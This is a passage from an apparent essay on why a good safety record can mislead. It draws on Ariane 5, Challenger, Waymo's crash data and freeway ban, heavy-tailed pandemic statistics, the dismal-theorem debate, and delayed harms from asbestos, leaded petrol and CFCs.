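All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that it meets the same mix of situations as before, and that each use is an independent trial. Makers of self-driving cars often update their software, and strictly speaking each update starts a new record unless the maker can show that it did not make the car less safe. Summer driving is poor evidence about winter driving, and one test car can't sample every region where a fleet will work. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare, but the approximation is worse when one event can affect many machines at once. If a thousand cars with identical software meet the same unusual fog on the same morning, the result is closer to one trial than to a thousand.

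In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher grants that the calculation's assumption that nothing changes is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful for exposing overoptimistic claims. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even under that assumption, it has certainly driven too few to support it in real conditions.

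The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, broke up within about 40 seconds because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The unit that tracked the rocket's motion was still running a routine that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number had stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

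The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had left the routine in place partly because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's expected trajectory. On that trajectory the software was certain to destroy the rocket, and successful Ariane 4 flights could not have revealed this, however many there were, because none had followed it. The backup did not help, because two copies of a program usually fail together if the cause is in the program.

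### Damage that NASA survived before Challenger

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his own appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100.

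The flight record could not settle that disagreement. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights rule out only risks above about 12 percent. Even if the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, there would be a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights. It lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights.

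But damage to the boosters was better evidence of the risk than a count of lost shuttles. After seven of the earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged O-rings in the same kind of joint. In one case the gas had eroded a ring to about a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next".

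In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers and engineers mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular story that managers knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, decided that they understood it and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back safely with similar or slightly worse damage, they took this as confirmation. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Feynman's version suggests that a clear-headed person should have caught the error. If Vaughan is right, competent people can make it together while following a respectable procedure, and adding more procedure may not prevent it.

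*Challenger* also took off in conditions outside the record, at about 2°C, when the coldest earlier launch had been at about 12°C. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching, but managers overruled them. The people in that discussion compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights makes the pattern plain, because all four of the coldest launches had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

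### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a record long enough to support some firm conclusions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
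| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row works out to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo raised the human injury rate on the assumption that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, which favours its cars in the comparison. Without that adjustment, they would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

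The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar result in a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes. The results varied by city, and in Austin the cars' overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

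The data therefore strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in the five areas studied. It is also reasonable to expect this to continue on the same streets, as long as software updates don't make the cars worse. That condition matters because Waymo pools results from many software releases. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

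Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure was for driving with no deaths, and one person died in January 2025 when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The cities in Waymo's comparison with human drivers also get little snow, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles.

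Waymo's cars had their worst trouble in 2026 on freeways. The company stopped freeway rides in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It recalled the software and updated it to handle closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*), and began returning to freeways at the end of July.

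On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. The next day, one tried to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. This was its second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

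This is consistent with the crash figures, because an average over all miles gives very little weight to rare situations and could look excellent even if the cars seriously endangered construction workers. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passed through an active construction closure, and that the cars were a thousand times more likely to injure someone there than a human driver is on an average mile. Their overall injury-crash rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82 to 81 percent.

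The second round of incidents also shows why a repair doesn't automatically restore confidence. After the summer's update, the cars had driven on freeways for only about three months and had encountered few closures. Bishop and colleagues had warned that, with machine learning systems, we can't assume that trying to fix a defect will make failures rarer.

Waymo said its cars' November encounters with construction zones involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would leave them out. California's regulators still treated the encounters as a warning. Feynman thought NASA should have treated its eroded O-rings the same way.

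## Heavy-tailed harms and the evidence from pandemics

For some hazards, even a fairly long record is a misleading guide to how bad accidents can get. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve of adult heights, the chance of an extreme value falls exponentially or faster as the value grows. *Heavy-tailed distributions of confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths in spatiotemporal space* (2022) uses "heavy-tailed" for any distribution in which this chance falls more slowly. Natural pandemics aren't a technology, but their record is one of the longest for a heavy-tailed harm, and statisticians have debated it in detail.

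### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes. If m is the size of the smallest event that counts, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(size > x) = (m/x)^α

Events ten times as large are a hundred times rarer when the tail exponent α is 2, but only ten times rarer when α is 1.

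We can see the effect on the average by sorting events into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band before. With an exponent α of 2, each band adds a tenth as much harm as the one below it, so the total quickly levels off. With an exponent of 1, every band adds the same amount, and the average is infinite because the formula has no top band. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before. The average is finite only when α is above 1, in which case it equals αm/(α − 1).

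Suppose that accidents with a machine cost at least $1 million each and that their tail exponent is 1.1. The average accident costs $11 million, but half of all accidents cost less than $1.9 million. The worst 1 percent cost more than $66 million each and $724 million on average, and account for about 66 percent of the total harm.

If the machine has two accidents a year, 25 years of use will produce a record of 50. The chance that none of the 50 is among the worst 1 percent is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent. Records without one show an average cost of about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true figure. With an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the same gap in the record would hardly matter:

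| Distribution | Share of all harm from the worst 1% of events | Average in records that contain none of them, as a share of the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6% | 95% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10% | 91% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 22% | 79% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 66% | 35% |

The average harm in a 50-accident record is an unbiased estimate, because across a huge number of such records the averages would themselves average $11 million. But a few records would contain a gigantic accident and have averages that were far too high, while most averages would be too low, so anyone with only one record will probably underestimate the harm. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 accidents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the worst 1 percent, and that one may be among the milder of them.

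### Seventy-two epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics that had each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which was then in its first months. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million. The Black Death alone killed an estimated 137.5 million, about 39 percent of all the deaths on the list. Without it, the average would drop to about 3 million. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the influenza of 1918 together account for nearly three-quarters of the deaths.

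They first went through the epidemics in date order, dividing the death toll of the deadliest so far by the running total of deaths. If the true average is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as the record grows, but it did not. They then used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the largest observations separately from the rest, to fit a Pareto-type curve to the 25 or so epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. Their estimate corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.62, well below 1, which implies an infinite average.

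An epidemic can't kill more people than there are, so the true average has to be finite. To allow for this, Cirillo and Taleb converted each death toll to a stretched scale on which the world's population, 7.7 billion, corresponds to infinity. The conversion barely changes any toll in the record. The Black Death's, for example, rises only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. For all epidemics on the list, it gave 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

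Old death tolls are often little better than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 altered copies of their data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 that left out between one and seven epidemics. The results still pointed to an infinite average. These checks don't cover the uncertainty from having so few large epidemics. The standard error of their estimate is large enough to allow an exponent of about 1.7. They accept that more data might make the average finite, though they think it would still be too erratic to trust.

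Cirillo and Taleb concluded that nobody should compare deaths from a contagious disease with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders, because only the disease can spread from one person to millions. They called fear of the new virus in early 2020 "responsible (and realistic) risk management", though some commentators called it paranoid because the virus had killed fewer people than everyday hazards had. They also argued that governments should plan for the worst plausible outcome rather than the average forecast of an epidemic model, just as Dutch engineers build dykes for the highest sea levels.

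### Would another curve fit as well?

The physicist Álvaro Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal can have a very heavy tail, but its average is always finite. It fitted all 72 epidemics well, whereas a Pareto curve fitted only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths.

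He then simulated records of 72 epidemics from the log-normal and ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on them. The simulated records looked like the real one. The deadliest event's share of the total did not shrink to zero in them either, even though the log-normal has a finite mean, because 72 events are too few for the shrinkage to show. A Pareto curve fit the 21 deadliest real epidemics well, but it also fit the largest 23 or so events in a typical simulated record, so a good fit to the largest events doesn't show that the underlying distribution is Pareto.

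The exponent also rose with the minimum death toll, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 for the deadliest. A true Pareto tail should give roughly the same exponent whatever the threshold, while a log-normal distribution produces this kind of increase.

Corral did not claim that the log-normal was correct, and he gave a theoretical reason why the tail might be Pareto instead. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out, but if the average is above one, the outbreak grows until people take measures that push the average back towards one. In a simple model, the sizes of outbreaks balanced at exactly one have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.5.

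The dispute matters less for policy than it might seem, because under either curve a few epidemics cause most of the deaths, and the average of past epidemics is probably too low an estimate for future ones. Corral used the log-normal to calculate the expected final toll of an epidemic that had already killed a million people, as COVID-19 had by then. The result was about 109 million, five times the average of the 18 past epidemics that had reached a million. He thought the number looked exaggerated, but it came from the curve with the finite average.

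The correction for finite population was a weaker part of the original study. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, tried other ways of stopping the curve near the size of the world's population. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the average ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million deaths, depending on the method. Cirillo and Taleb's method gave a result near the top of this range because it moves all the probability that the Pareto curve put above the world's population to just below it. This implies that about one in 700 of these large epidemics would kill almost everyone.

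No data can show which curve is right. Most of the curves differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics would have only about a 1 percent chance of containing one that large. Corral concluded that calculating the average is pointless, since the result depends on the analyst's choice of curve. A defender of the track-record argument needs that average, because expected harm is one of the two terms in the harm-benefit ratio.

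### How often extreme epidemics happen

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled a larger and more recent record, with 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They knew both the duration and the number of deaths for 182 of them. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, so that death tolls from 1650 and 1918 could be compared. The tail exponent was 0.71, close to Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

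The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so they let that number change over time while assuming that the distribution of intensity stayed the same. Combining the old intensities with the number of outbreaks in 2000–2019 gave these estimates for the present day:

| Event at least as intense as | Average interval | If new diseases emerged three times as often |
|---|---|---|
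| The influenza of 1918–1920 | 400 years | 127 years |
| COVID-19, at its officially reported toll | 59 years | not given |
| COVID-19, if nobody had tried to contain it | 209 years | about 70 years |

Marani and colleagues' best-known result is that a person has a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That figure is for an uncontained COVID-19, which they assumed would have killed eight times as many people. For a pandemic with COVID-19's reported toll, the same calculation gives about 82 percent, which corresponds to an average of one every 59 years. The reported toll was too low, however. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly three times the yearly rate that Marani and colleagues used. Correcting for this would roughly double the 59-year interval.

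The 95 percent range of 332 to 489 years for another pandemic like that of 1918 comes from varying each historical death toll at random by up to half. It therefore accounts for errors in the old figures, but not for the possibility that old epidemics are a poor guide to new ones.

In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues went much further and estimated the average interval between pandemics that kill most of humanity at under 12,000 years, even if a vaccine arrives within a year. Such a pandemic would be around ninety times as intense as the worst one in their data. Corral's objection applies fully here, because the record doesn't show whether the curve continues that far.

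### Records from before vaccines and air travel

Records of epidemics are less complete the further back they go. Cirillo and Taleb's list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 that began after 2007. Corral found that the list omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people, and he saw no reason to expect fewer omissions for other countries. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* counts 247 records of epidemics in China from before the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, and 5,091 from the Ming and Qing dynasties. Better record-keeping may explain part of that increase.

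Chroniclers were more likely to record a catastrophe than a local outbreak, so the gaps in the data make epidemics look deadlier on average than they were. When Corral used only the years from 1485 to 2000, which have a steadier record and exclude the Black Death, he got almost the same exponent as before. The heavy tail therefore doesn't depend on the Black Death, although he suspected that the shorter period had similar gaps.

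Marani and colleagues left out every epidemic after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had ended some of them, and they wanted to measure how diseases behave without intervention. Their forecast for today therefore combines the modern frequency of outbreaks with the severity of outbreaks before modern medicine, so it may overstate the danger. Antibiotics can now cure plague, the disease behind the Black Death, if patients get them early, and COVID-19 vaccines were in use within a year of the first reported cases.

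Other changes increase the danger. An infected passenger can now cross the world in a day, and people are disturbing more of the habitats where animal diseases circulate, which is why Marani and colleagues considered a tripling in the rate of new diseases. The world's population has also grown. The Antonine plague of the second century killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7 percent of the world's population, and the same share of the 2020 population would be 283 million people.

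These changes cast much more doubt on the estimated intervals than on the finding of a heavy tail. Medicine can make every epidemic smaller, but infections still multiply, and there may be no drug yet for the next dangerous virus. Corral thought old statistics had limited use today unless people repeated medieval mistakes. That is a good reason to doubt a figure such as 400 years, but it doesn't provide a better one. These records also don't cover engineered pathogens, which AI systems might help people make.

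### When the worst cases dominate cost-benefit analysis

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an economist multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results and compares the total with the cost of prevention. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argued that this procedure can break down when a harm has a heavy tail and no known limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

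His argument first supposes that the growth of people's consumption over the next two centuries follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. If economists knew how wide the curve was, they could safely ignore the most extreme disasters. But they have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than they estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve with a heavy tail. More observations make that tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

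People value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. Under a common assumption about aversion to risk, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth of its present level values an extra dollar 100 times as much, and someone whose consumption falls to a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. For large enough losses, this value rises faster than the probability of the loss falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up almost anything now to guarantee their descendants a little more.

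Weitzman did not take the infinite answer literally. He set a floor below which consumption could not fall without killing people, and based it on how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. On one set of plausible numbers, the floor was 1 percent of present consumption. If civilisation was worth ten times more than those numbers implied, the floor was 0.1 percent. Setting a floor makes the answer finite, but the answer grows without limit as the floor drops, and nobody knows where the floor should be. Weitzman thought the only legitimate way around this problem was strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited.

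William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economic modelling of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He objected in particular to its assumption that the loss becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. He explained in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) that a society that made this assumption would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

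Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that Nordhaus used the same kind of formula in his own climate models. If it gave absurd results in extreme cases, then the reassuring conclusions of those models also depended on an arbitrary choice. As a second example, he noted that economists had estimated the damage from small amounts of warming and extended the curve to large amounts, mostly because the formula was familiar. Other formulas fit the estimates for small amounts of warming equally well but imply that emissions should be cut much more deeply.

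In a simplified version of the theorem, the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is heavy and people's aversion to risk, on the usual scale, exceeds the tail exponent plus one. Nordhaus's 2010 paper estimated the exponent from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of cases. The exponent was about 4.2 for all the large declines and about 2.4 for the very worst, so risk aversion would have to be well above 3 for the expected loss to be infinite, whereas Weitzman had treated 2 as plausible.

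This argument relies on a track record, but each of those countries collapsed while most of the world could still trade with it and send aid. Their recoveries are therefore weak evidence about recovery from a disaster that hits every country at once.

Nordhaus made a stronger objection when he noted that the theorem contains no policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, their probability makes no difference to the choice between policies. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the infinite result applies, but that analysts should keep looking for one. Although the infinite result is fragile, Weitzman's more modest claim holds up better: when nobody can put a limit on the damage, the answer depends heavily on assumptions about events that have never happened, and a longer record of ordinary years does little to show which assumptions are right.

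### Testing for a heavy tail

A simple first check is the largest event's share of all the harm so far, and whether that share shrinks as the record grows. Another is to take only the accidents above some threshold and measure how far they exceed it on average. This average excess is the same at every threshold for an exponential distribution, but grows in proportion to the threshold for a Pareto distribution. In the invented example with an exponent of 1.1, accidents that cost more than $1 million exceed that amount by $10 million on average, and those that cost more than $100 million exceed it by $1 billion.

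Analysts can fit several curves to the record of past harms, such as the Pareto, the log-normal and the exponential, and test whether one fits significantly better than another. Corral's method of drawing artificial records shows whether the real record is long enough to distinguish the curves. Nordhaus described a way to check how much the rarest events affect a decision. For example, officials writing a building code might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. The rarest earthquakes matter little if the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, but they determine the decision if it keeps growing.

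All the statistical tests share a weakness. One enormous event can rule out a thin tail, but a record without one may still come from a heavy-tailed process, because most short records of such a process contain no enormous events. In August 1975, the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in central China failed during a typhoon, killing an estimated total of between about 26,000 and more than 150,000 people. A record of dam failures that ended in July would have looked far milder than one that ran a month longer.

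Reassurance therefore has to come mainly from knowing what limits the size of an accident. For a dam, the limit is the number of people living downstream, which can be very high. For an airliner, it is roughly the number of people on board and in its path. The deadliest airline accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. Data breaches, which are heavy-tailed, have no comparably low limit.

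Cirillo and Taleb listed car accidents among the thin-tailed risks without giving crash data, but the classification is supported by the physical limits on how many people a single crash can kill and by the fact that one crash rarely causes another elsewhere. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, chance alone would move the yearly total by only about 1 percent. A few years of records are therefore enough to measure the average well, and no single crash could be large enough to change it much. The track-record argument works for crashes like these, but it would need new support if millions of cars came to depend on the same software, because one faulty update could make them crash at the same time.

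## Harms that appear decades late, as with chemicals

Car crashes usually kill at once, but asbestos can kill someone forty years after they breathed in the dust. A record of every death so far can therefore leave out most of the harm from exposures that have already happened. Mégie (2006), writing about ozone depletion, lists latency among the ideas that should be applied to harder environmental problems.

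### From release to proof

A delayed harm usually comes to light in five steps. A factory or product releases a substance, and the substance builds up in the air, the soil or people's bodies. It does damage, such as scarring a lung. Someone detects the damage, which may take an X-ray or an instrument measuring the right part of the atmosphere. Finally, someone attributes it to the substance, which is hard if the illness has other causes or the patients changed jobs long ago. A safety record includes only harm that has gone through all five steps.

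The build-up follows a simple equation:

change in stock = emissions − decay

Suppose that factories release 1,000 tonnes of a gas each year and that 1 percent of the gas in the air breaks down each year. After thirty years, the air holds about 26,000 tonnes, and only about 260 tonnes break down each year. Cutting emissions by half would slow the build-up without stopping it. The factories would have to cut emissions by 74 percent to keep the amount in the air steady. If they stopped completely, half the gas would still be there 69 years later.

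When harms take years to appear, past harm is most misleading if use is growing. Suppose exposure to a substance doubles every five years and illness takes thirty years to appear. Exposure doubles six times in those thirty years, so the exposure that caused today's cases was one sixty-fourth of the current level. If each year's use eventually does twice as much harm as good, the harm visible this year is about 3 percent of this year's benefit. Even if everyone stopped using the substance tomorrow, annual new cases would keep rising for thirty years, to 64 times their present level.

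The size of this error depends on how fast use has grown:

| Exposure doubles every | Today's exposure, as a multiple of the exposure behind today's cases |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 64 |
| 10 years | 8 |
| 15 years | 4 |
| 30 years | 2 |
| Never (steady use) | 1 |

Real illnesses appear after a range of delays, so these numbers are approximate. But the last row shows when a good record can be reliable evidence. If people have used a substance at a steady rate for much longer than the illness takes to appear, today's cases are a fair measure of today's harm.

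### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health and described its particles as sharp and glass-like. Three decades later the government asked a medical inspector, E. R. A. Merewether, to find out how common lung disease was in asbestos textile factories. He examined 363 workers and published the results in 1930 with an engineer, C. W. Price:

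| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with scarred lungs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

A factory that had been open for four years could have had a perfect health record. Even the figure in the bottom row is probably too low, because Merewether examined only people who were still at work, and some of the sickest had already left.

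Britain brought in rules on factory dust in 1931, but they did little for the men who fitted asbestos insulation in shipyards and buildings, and asbestos use kept growing. Cancer took longer to recognise than lung scarring. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of one factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, mostly in people from a region that mined blue asbestos. Some patients had never worked with asbestos and had only lived near the mines.

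Mesothelioma usually appears thirty to fifty years after a person first breathes in asbestos fibres. In 1968, when British asbestos imports were close to their peak, doctors in Britain recorded 153 deaths from it. Most of those deaths came from exposure in the 1920s and 1930s, when the asbestos industry was much smaller. Britain banned all new use of asbestos in 1999, but in the 2010s about 2,500 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma there. Better diagnosis explains some of the increase, but not most of it. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, and the World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

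### Leaded petrol

The harm from leaded petrol stayed hidden for a different reason. Children lost some mental ability within a few years of taking in the lead, but for half a century hardly anyone measured losses that small.

According to Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, the American engineer Thomas Midgley announced in December 1921 that traces of lead stopped car engines from "knocking", or igniting their fuel too early. Everyone in the industry knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before the new petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service of a serious danger to public health. Workers at the plants that made the concentrated additive began to hallucinate and die. The Conversation reports six deaths at a Standard Oil plant in 1924 and eleven more at General Motors and DuPont plants around the same time.

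The companies treated these deaths as a problem of factory safety. At a public hearing in Washington in May 1925, a Standard Oil executive argued that the additive posed no risk to ordinary people because petrol diluted it more than a thousand to one. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee call this hearing a "one day trial" and note that many experts there warned of the additive's likely health effects.

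Official tests favoured the companies. According to a timeline in The Nation, a Bureau of Mines study cleared the additive in 1924, the same year that General Motors' own medical committee gave a very cautious report. After the hearing, a committee of experts appointed by the Surgeon General spent about seven months examining 252 drivers and garage workers. It found no clear case of lead poisoning and saw no good reason for a ban. It also warned that wider use or longer exposure might reveal harms that its short study could not, and asked for the research to continue. The government left most of that research to scientists paid by the industry. Their leader, Robert Kehoe, argued for decades that only evidence of actual poisoning would justify restricting the product, and he looked for poisoning that doctors could see in a patient.

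In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that the people Kehoe used for comparison had also taken in lead. Patterson estimated that a typical American carried about a hundred times the natural amount, so a normal level was not necessarily safe. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in children's baby teeth. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least.

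*Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that in American surveys from 1976, the average level of lead in people's blood fell closely in line with the amount in petrol. Blood lead had dropped by 78 percent by 1988–1991, although reductions of lead in food cans and paint also helped. Officials cut the permitted amount of lead in American petrol by about 90 percent in the mid-1980s and banned it from road fuel in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

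A 2022 estimate put the total IQ loss from lead among Americans alive in 2015 at 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. The figure is far from exact because it relies on reconstructed blood lead levels for the years before surveys began. No parent or doctor could notice a loss of 2.6 points in one child. But if every child's score dropped by that much, the number scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise by nearly half.

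### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which at first made refrigerators much safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s contained gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1930 Midgley breathed in a lungful of CFC vapour in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it, which showed that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they don't burn and do little harm to people who breathe small amounts.

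CFCs do not break down near the ground. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the air far out over the Atlantic and calculated that, for one common type, most of what had ever been released was still in the atmosphere. In 1973 he wrote that their presence was "no conceivable hazard". More than forty years of use supported that view at the time, but the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved* says he later found it to be completely wrong.

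The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gas would eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break it apart and free its chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, and ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, treats their 1974 paper as a model of how scientists can foresee a hazard. Molina and Rowland had no record of damage to work from, so they reasoned from how the molecule behaves. Norton thinks any inference from experience needs this kind of fact about the case.

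Molina and Rowland had warned of gradual ozone thinning high in the stratosphere, but they did not foresee the worst of the loss. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The loss was much lower in the atmosphere than the models had predicted, because chlorine was reacting on the surfaces of icy clouds, which the models had left out. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as possible errors.

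The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls them, in 1987. The Open University says negotiators agreed it before anyone had evidence linking the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues projected that, under the treaty as strengthened by then, skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe would peak at almost 10 percent above normal in about 2060, some sixty years after the ozone layer was at its thinnest. They projected that cases would quadruple by 2100 without a treaty.

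Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world was escaping "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, gave a good reason to agree. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and if manufacturers had built their refrigerants around it, he said, there would probably have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it. Bromine compounds might well have passed the same two safety tests.

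### How the repair is going

The ozone layer's recovery is also the best evidence that people can correct a delayed, global harm. Governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Montreal Protocol's Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

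The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of progress, because Antarctic weather affects it so much. The 2025 hole ranked as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds, and notes that ozone levels inside the hole stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s.

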